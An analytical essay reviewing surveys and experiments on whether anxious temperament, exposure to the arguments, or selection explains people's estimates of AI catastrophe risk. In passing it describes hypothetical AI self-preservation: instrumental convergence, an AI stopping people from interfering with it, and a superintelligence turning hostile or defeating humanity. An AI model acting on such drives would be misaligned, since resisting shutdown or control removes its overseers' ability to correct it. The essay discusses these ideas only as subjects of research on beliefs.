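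Guingrich and Graziano's *P(doom) versus AI optimism* sounds like the closest test, but it didn't ask people for a numerical estimate of risk. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's stated estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, but the researchers used it to mean extremely negative attitudes. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that 402 Americans rated statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world" in June 2023, some of them after chatting with a chatbot for at least ten minutes. Most disagreed with the alarming statements. People higher in neuroticism had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact.

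This survey used the same ten-item personality test as the 2018 EA Survey, which gives higher neuroticism scores to people who call themselves "anxious, easily upset". Such people will tend to agree with any statement that begins "I worry that", whatever the worry is about. Some of the correlation between neuroticism and fear of AI therefore arises because both measures ask people how anxious they are. Researchers could estimate how much by asking the same people about several unrelated worries and checking whether neuroticism correlates more strongly with fear of AI than with those worries.

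People also have many kinds of fears about AI. Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, gave 1,151 people a 63-item questionnaire and found that the answers fell into nine groups, including discomfort with using AI, fear of surveillance and fear of losing one's job. Only one group, with three items, concerned machines rebelling against or dominating humans. *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education* reports that more neurotic Chinese medical students tended to be more concerned about data privacy and security. So a neurotic person may score high on "AI anxiety" without ever having thought about extinction.

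In *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) asked 159 Americans about the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts improving itself. People who feared it more also tended to expect worse consequences, with a correlation of 0.51. That is strong by the standards of this research, but fear accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in expectations.

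Group differences in fear also didn't match group differences in expected consequences. Women were more afraid of the singularity than men but didn't expect significantly worse consequences. People who couldn't program expected worse consequences than programmers did but weren't significantly more afraid. The study had 159 participants, so a larger one might find either of the missing differences. The consequences on the questionnaire were also things like more loneliness, which are much less severe than extinction. Still, these results suggest that a more frightened group won't necessarily give higher estimates.

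Suppose neuroticism correlates at 0.19 with fear of AI, and fear of AI correlates at 0.51 with people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe. If neuroticism affects these estimates only by making people more afraid of AI, its correlation with them will be 0.19 × 0.51 ≈ 0.10. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, people one standard deviation above the mean in neuroticism would give estimates about 2.5 points higher on average.

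But neuroticism might also affect estimates in other ways. Anxious people could interpret ambiguous evidence pessimistically without feeling frightened, or they could lower their estimates because they know they tend to catastrophise. Those two correlations alone are compatible with any correlation between neuroticism and estimates from about −0.75 to 0.94. The extremes are unlikely, but more studies of fear won't narrow the range much. Studies would need to measure people's neuroticism and ask the same people for their estimates.

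### Which causes do anxious effective altruists favour?

Rethink Priorities looked for links between personality and cause priorities in its 2018 survey. It averaged each person's priority for AI risk, other existential risks, pandemics and nuclear security, then subtracted their average priority for global poverty and mental health, so a high score meant favouring longtermist causes. People with high scores had slightly lower empathic concern and were a little less inclined to imagine things from other people's point of view and to search through alternatives. Neuroticism had no statistically significant link with the score after accounting for age and sex.

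The sample of about 1,500 people was large enough that a strong link between neuroticism and favouring these causes would have shown up. A study of n people has at least a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation of about 2.8 / √n or larger. For 1,500 people that is 0.07, or closer to 0.1 after correcting for testing several traits.

People's cause priorities are an imperfect measure of how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. Someone may think one is likely but prefer to fund malaria nets because they are sure the nets work. Another person may estimate the risk at 1% and still put AI first because they care so much about future generations. The score also combines AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and it counts mental health in the opposite direction. If anxious people cared more about both AI and mental health, the two effects would partly cancel out.

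Another analysis of the same survey helps with that last problem because it treats each cause separately. An EA Forum contributor who was learning statistics used the answers of nearly 1,200 people. For each of 11 causes, the contributor compared people who called it the top priority with people who would give it no resources, on each of five traits, for a total of 55 comparisons.

The contributor predicted in writing beforehand that open people would favour AI safety, conscientious people would favour animal welfare, and less emotionally stable people would favour mental health. None of these predictions held. Supporters and opponents of spending on mental health differed less in emotional stability than in any other trait, so the cancelling-out explanation looks unlikely.

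The prediction about openness also failed, so this analysis doesn't support another forum commenter's suggestion that openness, the trait on which effective altruists rated themselves highest, might drive their high estimates of AI risk. The suggestion is reasonable, since open people may be more willing to take a strange-sounding argument seriously.

Ten of the 55 comparisons were statistically significant. For instance, people who put animal welfare first were less emotionally stable than those who would give it nothing (p = 0.026). None of the nine results that the contributor described involved AI safety.

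With so many comparisons, some will look significant by luck, so anyone who reports the most striking one will nearly always have something to report. At the usual 5% threshold, a test will give a significant result one time in 20 even when there is no real effect. If there were no real effects in any of the 55 tests, we'd expect 55 × 0.05 = 2.75 false positives, and if the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁵, or about 94%.

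However, a commenter calculated that if there were no real differences, ten or more significant results would occur only 0.04% of the time. This is a decent argument that some of the ten differences are real, but the calculation treats the tests as independent, and they weren't, because the same people appeared in many of them.

The analysis ran 55 tests, and we can't tell which of the ten results significant at the 0.05 level are real. The simplest correction divides that threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 55 ≈ 0.0009. The smallest p-value was 0.009, about ten times the corrected threshold, so none of the ten results pass. They would also fail a less strict correction that commenters recommended, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results.

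Even a real difference might reflect something other than personality, such as gender. In the comparison with the smallest p-value, people who gave climate change top priority were more conscientious than people who would give it no resources. But women in the survey were much more supportive of spending on climate change than men, and women also tend to score higher on conscientiousness. Very few respondents said that a cause deserved either top priority or no resources, and people who pick such extreme answers may also be unusual in other ways. The contributor later noted that they wrote the post largely for fun and practice.

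One Rethink Priorities researcher recalled that an earlier analysis of the Big Five and cause priorities, which used the full range of answers instead of only the two ends, found mostly nothing. The researcher suspected that this was partly because the personality test was very short. That may be so, but a short test wouldn't hide a large effect. Even if the test's reliability was only 0.5, a true correlation of 0.20 would still appear as about 0.14, which a survey of this size should have detected.

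### Predicting researchers' views from their traits

Alignment researchers' temperament does seem related to their opinions. AE Studio trained a random forest to predict its respondents' opinions from their scores on the psychological questionnaires, and the predictions were significantly better than chance. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. It can detect patterns that a correlation would miss, such as a trait that matters only in combination with another.

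AE Studio's write-up reports that how much people valued liberty was the most useful score for predicting support for a pause or dramatic slowdown in AI development, and self-control was the most useful for predicting whether they saw promise in methods of controlling AI. Neuroticism wasn't the most useful score for either opinion.

These results are weak evidence about anxiety. The write-up gives no accuracy figure, so "better than chance" could mean 55% correct where guessing would get 50%. The questionnaires also covered moral values, so the predictions may partly reflect people's politics rather than their temperament. For example, someone who distrusts government will probably dislike a government-enforced pause, however calm they are. The opinions were also about what researchers should do about AI, not how likely a catastrophe is.

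With about 125 people, AE Studio's survey would usually detect only correlations of 0.25 or more, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of neuroticism. It did find one correlation, of 0.19 (p = 0.03), between preferring smaller rewards sooner and favouring theoretical alignment research. AE Studio suggested that people who discount the future may feel less urgency and so be happier with impractical work. But this was one of a very large number of possible pairs of traits and opinions, and, as with the 55 comparisons, some would be expected to correlate this strongly by chance.

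### Being frightened by an argument you reject

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who didn't help to create it. The threat is supposed to work because people today can foresee the punishment and act to avoid it. The 2016 LessWrong survey offers a rare chance to compare feeling with belief, because it asked whether people had felt anxious about the basilisk and whether they thought the argument was correct. Of those who answered, 331 people (about a fifth) had felt some anxiety, and only 75 thought the argument was correct without reservation. So even if all 75 were anxious, more than three-quarters of the anxious people didn't fully accept the argument.

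The number of true believers may be even smaller. Eight of the 75 had said earlier in the survey that they didn't know what the basilisk was, and in most surveys a few percent of people agree with almost anything.

The anxiety was much more common among people with an anxiety disorder or OCD, so temperament clearly had something to do with it. Autism raised the chances by less. Of the 331, 57% chose the answer "Yes but only because I worry about everything". These people apparently knew that their anxiety came more from their own temperament than from the basilisk. If they can make the same distinction about AI in general, their estimates of AI risk might be no higher than anyone else's.

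The basilisk finding may well not apply to ordinary arguments for AI risk. Most readers reject the basilisk argument, and it's easier to dismiss a fear when the people around you think it is silly. Many people on LessWrong take the ordinary arguments seriously, so an anxious reader has less reason to discount the fear. The survey's organisers didn't report whether people with anxiety disorders were more likely to think the basilisk argument correct, which would have been a more direct test of whether anxiety changes beliefs.

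### Would a narrow range of temperaments hide the link?

Rethink Priorities warned that correlations among effective altruists may be weaker than in the general population because of range restriction. If everyone in a group is about equally anxious, differences in anxiety can't explain much of the difference in their opinions, even if anxiety strongly affects opinions in general.

There is a formula for the size of this effect. If the correlation in the whole population is r, and the group's standard deviation on the trait is u times the population's, then the correlation inside the group will be

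r' = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)).

This assumes that the group was selected on the trait itself and the trait affects opinions in the same way at every level. With r = 0.20 and u = 0.7, the top of the fraction is 0.14 and the bottom is about 0.99, so r' is about 0.14. With selection this strong, the trait would explain about 2% of the variation in opinions instead of 4%.

Effective altruists don't seem to have a narrow range of neuroticism. Their standard deviation in 2018 was 1.53, about 1.08 times the 1.42 in Gosling's norms for the same test, which come from about 1,800 students. With that ratio, a correlation of 0.20 among students would be about 0.21 among effective altruists. Students are a fairly uniform group, so a sample of all adults might be more varied, but it would have to be much more varied for range restriction to matter.

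Data from LessWrong readers in 2012 support the same conclusion. They reported their neuroticism as percentiles, which by definition are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in the norm group, giving a standard deviation of 100 / √12 ≈ 28.9. The readers' standard deviation was 29.0, so their neuroticism varied as much as the norm group's, though it was lower on average. Their openness varied slightly less, with a standard deviation of 25.7, which would reduce a correlation of 0.20 to about 0.18.

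Range restriction is therefore a poor explanation for the weak links between neuroticism and cause priorities. It might still affect results for AI safety researchers, who are a more selected group than a website's readers because grantmakers and employers choose them. AE Studio's write-up doesn't give the spread of their neuroticism scores.

The formula also assumes that people are selected on the trait alone. If anxious people take up the work at lower estimates of AI risk than calm people do, as in the earlier example of scrupulous researchers, then the more anxious people in the field could give lower estimates than their calmer colleagues, even if anxiety slightly raises a person's estimate.

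### A correlation nobody has published

Data for a better test have been public since 2012. In that year's LessWrong survey, 1,095 people estimated the probability that humanity will avoid a global catastrophe. Their estimates varied widely, with a mean of 71.1%, a median of 80% and a standard deviation of 25.5 points. Up to 449 of these people also reported their neuroticism. The survey's write-up reports tests of several other hypotheses but not the correlation between neuroticism and these estimates, which seems never to have been published.

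The write-up does report that estimates of catastrophe belonged to what its author called a science-fiction cluster, along with the simulation hypothesis, drugs that stop ageing, and cryonics (freezing people who have died so that future medicine might revive them). Anxious pessimism wouldn't obviously make someone expect cryonics or anti-ageing drugs to work. A general readiness to give strange ideas a high probability would explain the cluster better, although nobody seems to have compared these estimates with openness, the obvious trait to look at, either.

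| Data | People with a neuroticism score | Smallest correlation it would usually detect | Published result for neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Survey 2018 | About 1,500 | 0.07 | No significant link with favouring longtermist causes |
| LessWrong survey 2012 | 449 | 0.13 | None for estimates of catastrophe |
| AE Studio's alignment survey, 2024 | About 125 | 0.25 | Not the top predictor of either opinion described |

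Even if someone correlated neuroticism with the risk estimates in the LessWrong survey, the result would cover catastrophes of every kind, not just AI. A respondent who gave a 40% chance of disaster may have been thinking of an engineered pandemic. Only 160 respondents considered unfriendly AI the most likely disaster, and about 60 of them reported their neuroticism, assuming they did so at the same rate as everyone else. In a group that small, an analysis would usually detect a correlation only if it were 0.36 or more.

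A new survey could do much better by measuring each person's neuroticism and asking how afraid of AI they are and how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. Ideally, it would also ask for the probabilities of a few unrelated events, such as earthquakes and bankruptcies. If anxious people gave higher estimates for everything, their AI estimates would probably reflect a general habit of expecting the worst. If only their AI estimates differed, the explanation would more likely involve AI itself or the people who worry about it.

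Estimates of AI risk cluster at the low end, so a correlation based on percentage points could be misleading. Moving from 1% to 5% adds only four percentage points but makes the odds of catastrophe about five times as high, while moving from 40% to 60% adds 20 points but only slightly more than doubles the odds. If anxiety multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, the correlation will mostly reflect people near the middle of the scale and miss the effect on those who think the risk is small.

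## Does exposure to the arguments explain high estimates better?

People might give high estimates of AI risk simply because they have studied the arguments and found them convincing. If so, a calm reader should raise their estimate about as much as an anxious one, and a community of readers should be more worried than non-readers, whatever their temperaments. Reading about AI risk seems to make people more worried, but the effects in experiments are small. People who have read a lot about it chose to keep reading, so their views are poor evidence of how reading affects everyone else.

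### Knowing the arguments and worrying about them

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The 111 AI experts who responded rated how well they knew eight terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety.

One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. The idea is central to many arguments for AI risk, since it implies that an AI could resist human control without hating people. Only 21% of the experts knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it.

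Experts who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated (r = −0.23) or that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (r = −0.30). Field suggests that skepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

A correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion, and most of that correlation may come from the safety researchers, who made up about a tenth of the sample. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. These averages imply a correlation of about −0.4 between being a safety researcher and agreeing. If being a safety researcher also had a correlation of 0.5 with knowing the term, that would create a correlation of about −0.2 (−0.4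 × 0.5) between knowing the term and agreeing, even if knowing it made no difference to anyone else's opinion.

The results for a better-known term also fit the exposure hypothesis poorly. Two-thirds of the experts knew at least a little about the "AI alignment problem", but how well they knew it was only weakly related to whether they thought the risks were overstated (r = −0.10). If learning the basic argument changed people's minds, this correlation should have been stronger. Knowing the more obscure terms may mostly be a sign that someone was interested enough to read further.

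Experts could also be concerned without knowing the literature. Of the experts surveyed, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. The second statement is close to instrumental convergence, so some experts apparently believed the idea without knowing the term.

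Among the general public, knowing more about AI doesn't seem to go with more worry. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans how much they knew about AI and how concerned they were about 16 possible problems. Travis M., in *Study Report*, found essentially no relationship between self-rated knowledge and average concern (a rank correlation of −0.06). More complicated curves didn't fit better. Only ten participants called themselves experts, too few to show much about that group.

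Both results can be true because knowing about AI is different from knowing the arguments about its dangers. In Field's own data, experts who knew more about Markov random fields, a technical tool in machine learning, were more likely to say that artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about (r = 0.28). Worry may therefore decrease with technical knowledge and increase with knowledge of the safety arguments. A question about "knowledge of AI" combines the two kinds of knowledge, and most Americans who call themselves knowledgeable have probably used chatbots a lot rather than read about instrumental convergence.

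The two surveys also measured different worries. Clearer Thinking's average included deepfakes, scams, job losses and low-quality AI content, and superintelligence ranked 13th of 16. This difference probably matters less than the difference in knowledge, because people who said they knew more about AI weren't noticeably more worried about superintelligence either.

### What happens when people read about the danger

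Surveys can't show whether reading makes people worried or worried people read more. Experiments can, by deciding at random who reads what.

Scott Alexander ran one of the first AI persuasion experiments on readers of Slate Star Codex in September 2016. In the invitation, *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), he asked people to read an essay and answer questions, and told them they could stop whenever they lost interest. The last digit of their birth date determined which of five essays they got. Four were arguments that AI is dangerous, and the fifth was a placebo about whether we live in a simulation. About half the participants also answered the questions before reading their essay.

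Alexander's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) reports that people's concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The four AI essays had about equal effects, and together they raised concern clearly more than the placebo did. *AI Persuasion Followup Survey* (2016) found that about two-thirds of the effect remained when Alexander contacted the participants again a month later.

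Participants also changed their answers about AI itself. Their average rating of how likely a superintelligent AI was to turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8, and their average rating of how likely it was to defeat humanity rose from 6.8 to 7.1. So the essays probably changed people's beliefs about AI as well as frightening them, which supports the exposure hypothesis.

However, politeness may explain some of the increase. A commenter pointed out that people could easily tell when an essay was trying to persuade them, and might have given higher answers to be agreeable, especially to a blogger they liked. Alexander replied that half of the participants had no earlier answer to raise, and that their final answers were much like the others'. The commenter said this didn't solve the problem, because people can be polite without having answered before.

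It's also odd that newcomers didn't respond much more strongly than everyone else. About 60% of the participants already knew the debate fairly well. Those who knew only a little became 0.8 points more concerned, which wasn't clearly different from the overall average of 0.5. If the essays worked by teaching people new arguments, people who had already heard the arguments should have changed much less. Perhaps a reminder is enough to make people more concerned for a while, or perhaps politeness explains part of the increase.

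Dropout also weakens the one-month result. According to a commenter, 3,627 people took the first survey and 2,347 took the second, so about a third dropped out. If the people who found the essays unconvincing were the least likely to return, the effect faded more than it seems.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran a larger, more recent experiment that used headlines instead of essays. Its three studies included 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a short introductory text. Others saw headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw no headlines.

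The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first study, and by 0.25 in the third. On a scale from 1 to 10, also used in the third study, the increase was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

For those ratings, participants judged how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem. Hoes and Gilardi later worried that this wording mixed several things, so they added separate questions about likelihood and impact. Someone can believe that AI could kill everyone and still think that very unlikely. A headline also contains hardly any argument, so these studies mostly show how people react to hearing that others are alarmed.

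Clearer Thinking's 2025 study came closer to testing the arguments themselves. It randomly assigned 200 people to read a one-sentence definition of each danger and 203 people to read the same sentence plus a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence explained instrumental convergence in plain language, using the example of an AI that is told to make as much money as possible and so would want to stop anyone from interfering.

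The people who read the longer descriptions were 0.14 points more concerned on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But even the short definitions listed 16 things that could go wrong, so reading the list may have worried both groups. Participants rated their general concern about AI at the beginning and end of the study, which could help test this, but Travis M. doesn't report how much it changed.

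Expressed as a share of each scale, the effects are quite similar:

| What people read | Average increase in concern or perceived danger | Share of the scale | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long essay on AI risk, 2016 | 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 10 | 6% | About two-thirds remained after a month |
| Five headlines about AI catastrophe, 2024 | 0.28 and 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 5 | 7% and 6% | No follow-up |
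| Longer descriptions of 16 dangers, 2025 | 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, not significant | 4% | No follow-up |

Field tried something similar with experts, who read one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 per article. With groups that small, the study could reliably detect a difference between two articles only if it was at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which would be a large effect for five minutes of reading.

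Small effects could add up over years of reading. Among Alexander's participants, familiarity with AI risk correlated with concern at 0.47. If concern had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, people one standard deviation more familiar with the subject would be about 1.2 points more concerned (0.47 × 2.5). That is three to four times the increase that remained a month after reading one essay, so a few essays could produce it if each added as much as the first. But Alexander thought the correlation probably arose partly because people study AI risk when they already think it matters.

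None of these experiments measured personality, so they can't show whether calm people respond to the arguments as much as anxious people do. The exposure explanation predicts that they would, which is the main difference between it and the temperament explanation. This would be easy to test. Researchers could give people a neuroticism questionnaire a week before they read the essay, so that the essay couldn't affect their answers, and then compare how much the estimates of calm and anxious people changed.

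### Eight weeks of argument

The strongest evidence against the exposure hypothesis comes from an adversarial collaboration run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which people who disagreed about AI risk spent two months arguing about it and working together to find out why they disagreed. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, reports the results.

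The project ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. Eleven were skeptics who had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The remaining eleven were AI safety researchers and other knowledgeable people whom the organisers expected to put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

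The skeptics had plenty of exposure to the arguments. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, their full report on the project, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues explain that the organisers asked the skeptics to read a long series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a funder of AI safety work, along with other introductions to the subject. Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. Most of the skeptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

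| | Skeptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |

The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell. Five of them raised their estimates because they had changed their minds, and four lowered them. So after 80 hours with the best arguments the organisers could find, the skeptics were about as likely to become less worried as more worried. The disagreement didn't depend on the exact definition of a catastrophe. When asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group gave a median of 32% and the skeptics gave 1%.

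This is a serious problem for the idea that anyone who studies the arguments will end up worried, but the skeptics weren't typical newcomers. The organisers had chosen them from a 2022 forecasting tournament in which they had already discussed AI risk and kept their estimates below 1%. Anyone the arguments had persuaded in 2022 couldn't have been among the skeptics in 2023.

Adversarial collaborations don't usually end with people changing sides. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects, mostly about scientific theories, whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave more complicated answers, such as that each theory had evolved a bit.

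The experiments tested how brief reading affected people with varied opinions, and the collaboration tested how long argument affected people who had already made up their minds. The hypothesis is mostly about long exposure in people who are still undecided, which nobody seems to have tested. Researchers could pay a random selection of university students to study the arguments for and against AI risk for 20 hours, and compare them with students paid to study something else.

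### Worldview and temperament

Anxious temperament is an unlikely explanation for the gap that remains after hours of argument, given the two groups' other forecasts. Both groups thought AI would very probably surpass humans at most economically important thinking by 2100, with medians of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40%.

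People who are simply gloomier should give higher probabilities of disaster over any period. Here the gap between the concerned participants and the skeptics was very large for disaster before 2100 but fairly small over a thousand years, because the skeptics expected events to happen much more slowly. The median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

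In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for every possible cause of extinction, including nuclear and biological weapons. A general tendency to expect disaster could explain that, and so could working on disasters for a living. But the gap was much larger for AI than for the other causes, so a general tendency can't explain all of the difference.

Rosenberg and colleagues think the groups disagreed partly because of their broader views of the world. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes extinction within a few decades unlikely. The concerned participants reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on most continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the skeptics wanted to see AI systems doing dangerous things.

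How much someone trusts long arguments can greatly affect their estimate. Suppose an argument for catastrophe has five steps. Someone who gives each step a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier ones hold, will put the conclusion at 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%. Someone who gives each step 30% will put it at 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%. The second person may understand every step and be no calmer than the first.

Worldview could still depend on temperament in ways that have little to do with anxiety. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the skeptics spent more time on each question, met more deadlines and replied more readily to emails, and suggested that they might be more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned participants were more open to experience, which might make them readier to accept strange arguments. But neither group took a personality test, and the skeptics may have seemed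 more diligent because enthusiastic forecasters had more spare time than AI safety researchers.

Peers may also influence people's estimates. Participants forecast many events that might change their minds by 2030, and one of the most informative for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The organisers thought trust in peers' judgement was a more likely explanation than a desire to fit in. Someone who joins LessWrong encounters both the arguments and a community of worried people, and either could raise their estimate.

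### Who keeps reading

People who find the first essay on AI risk convincing have a good reason to read more, while those who find it silly probably won't read a second. After a few years, the people who know the arguments best will mostly be people who believed them early on, even if the later essays changed nobody's mind.

Suppose 1,000 people read an introduction to AI risk, and 200 of them find it convincing. Of those still reading, 90% of the convinced and half of the unconvinced go on to each further essay. After five more essays, about 118 convinced readers and 25 unconvinced ones remain. The share of remaining readers who are convinced has risen from 20% to more than 80%, though nobody has changed their mind. A survey of all 1,000 people would show a strong correlation between reading and worry, entirely because the convinced were more likely to keep reading.

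Readers also stop for reasons unrelated to whether an argument is sound. In Alexander's experiment, one person gave up in the second paragraph because the essay was boring, and another stopped at an incorrect guess about what they were thinking. 70% of participants finished their essay, but if 30% of the remaining readers gave up at each essay in a series of ten, fewer than 3% would finish all ten.

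Fear can drive people away too. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction fail to engage the public partly because people avoid thinking about death. They also argue that people become more concerned about AI when messages focus on closer problems such as jobs, relationships and mental health.

This filter affects the public debate as well as surveys. In a LessWrong comment, Schubert points out that people who expect AI to do little good or harm tend not to take part, so others underestimate their number. That leaves the debate to people who think AI is enormously important, including some who are optimistic about it.

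People concerned about AI risk often reply that their critics haven't engaged with the arguments. In the LessWrong discussion *but have they engaged with the arguments*, one participant said that many critics had engaged badly, which made their opinions less credible. Another agreed that bad criticism is some evidence for the arguments, but argued that there was also a selection effect. Someone who decides after ten pages that an argument is weak has little reason to spend a month writing a careful rebuttal, so most of the best potential critics may never write anything.

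The filter doesn't show that the believers are wrong. Most people who have read ten books on homeopathy probably believe in it, and the same is probably true of evolution. The agreement of dedicated readers is weak evidence in both cases, and anyone who wants to know which belief is true has to look at the arguments.

Selection by belief also makes the effect of temperament harder to detect. If anxious people are more likely to find the first essay convincing, they will be more likely to keep reading, so some of what looks like selection by belief will be selection by temperament. Researchers who followed people over time, as suggested earlier, could separate the two by also recording when each person stopped reading.

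### When the same people change their minds

If a person's neuroticism hardly changes between 2023 and 2026 but their estimate of AI risk doubles, neuroticism alone can't explain the increase. This is a good argument against the view that such estimates only express temperament.

One example is the 2026 essay described earlier. Its writer had accepted the arguments years before, but the danger began to feel real only after news of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Neither a fixed temperament nor exposure to the arguments explains that timing.

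News can also make people less worried. Six of the eleven concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration lowered their estimates during those two months, and none raised theirs. Three of the six explained that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because slowing down AI research had come to seem more feasible. Another said the reaction had exceeded their already fairly high expectations.

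Schubert calls the mistake these participants were correcting "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to underestimate how strongly people will react to dangers they can see coming. Schubert thinks it affects the AI risk debate to some extent. If so, people's estimates may have been too high for a reason unrelated to anxiety.

These cases show that individuals change, but not what is happening to a whole community. People who write essays about changing their minds are unusual, and the collaboration included only eleven concerned people. Surveys repeated over several years would cover more people, but the average level of worry can rise because the community's membership changes, even if no individual becomes more worried.

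A community's average risk estimate can rise without anyone changing their own estimate. Suppose 50 calm members put the risk at 10% and 50 anxious members put it at 30%, for an average of 20%. Over five years, 25 calm members lose interest and leave, and 25 anxious people who also say 30% replace them. The community now has 25 calm and 75 anxious members, and its average is 25%. Someone comparing surveys from the start and end of that period might attribute the five-point rise to the arguments or the latest AI models.

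The solution is to compare each person's answers with their own earlier answers, as Alexander did over a month. Even then, temperament could affect how much people change. Suppose a worrying piece of news raises calm people's estimates by two points and anxious people's by six. Temperament, though stable, would then explain part of the increase. Change over time therefore rules out temperament as the only cause of high estimates, but not as something that makes people respond more strongly to bad news.

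## Who answers surveys of AI researchers?

In published surveys, researchers' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe ranges from about 5% to 30%, and much of the difference comes from whom the organisers asked. Some organisers write to everyone who recently published research on AI. Others write to people who already work on AI risk, or post a link where such people will see it, as AE Studio did. A survey of the whole field includes many people who have barely thought about extinction, but most of those invited don't reply. A survey of people who work on AI risk usually gets more replies, but most of the respondents chose their jobs because they take the danger seriously.

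### Asking the whole field

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, runs the best-known survey of the whole field. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the 2022 and 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For the 2023 survey, they tried to reach everyone who had published the year before at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. The paper's first version, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a 15% response rate. The researchers offered each respondent $50 because paid invitations had received substantially more replies than unpaid ones in a pilot.

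Each respondent got one of three questions about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power:

| Cause and period | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, at any time | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

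Loss of control is only one way that AI advances could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than a disaster from AI advances in general. Yet the people asked about loss of control gave higher estimates on average, and the difference is probably too large to be due to chance. Naming a mechanism may have made the disaster easier to imagine, so differences of a few points between surveys could come from wording alone.

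AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but doesn't seem to have published the results.

The 2023 survey had a 15% response rate, so it directly shows only that about 7.5% of the researchers it reached put the risk at 5% or more. The views of the other 85% are unknown. In the comments on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), one reader suspected that many unconcerned researchers never opened the survey and would have answered differently.

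Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gives several reasons to doubt this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so most people had little chance to decline because of their views on extinction. Only about 15% of those who saw the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end.

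The best check is to look at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, since they're unlikely to have taken the survey out of passion for the subject. Their median was also 5%.

AI safety researchers probably answered more often than others. A handful wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. But only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest. If all of them were safety researchers and gave the highest estimates in the survey, removing them would move the median to the answer now at about the 45th percentile (0.5 × 0.897), which AI Impacts says is still 5%. The mean is easier to distort. If a tenth of respondents averaged 60%, they would contribute six of its 16 points.

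AI Impacts also looked up demographic details for many of the people who hadn't replied. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded at 84% of the overall rate and gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate made the survey slightly understate the field's concern. But nobody can look up how anxious a non-respondent is, so this method can't show whether temperament affected who responded.

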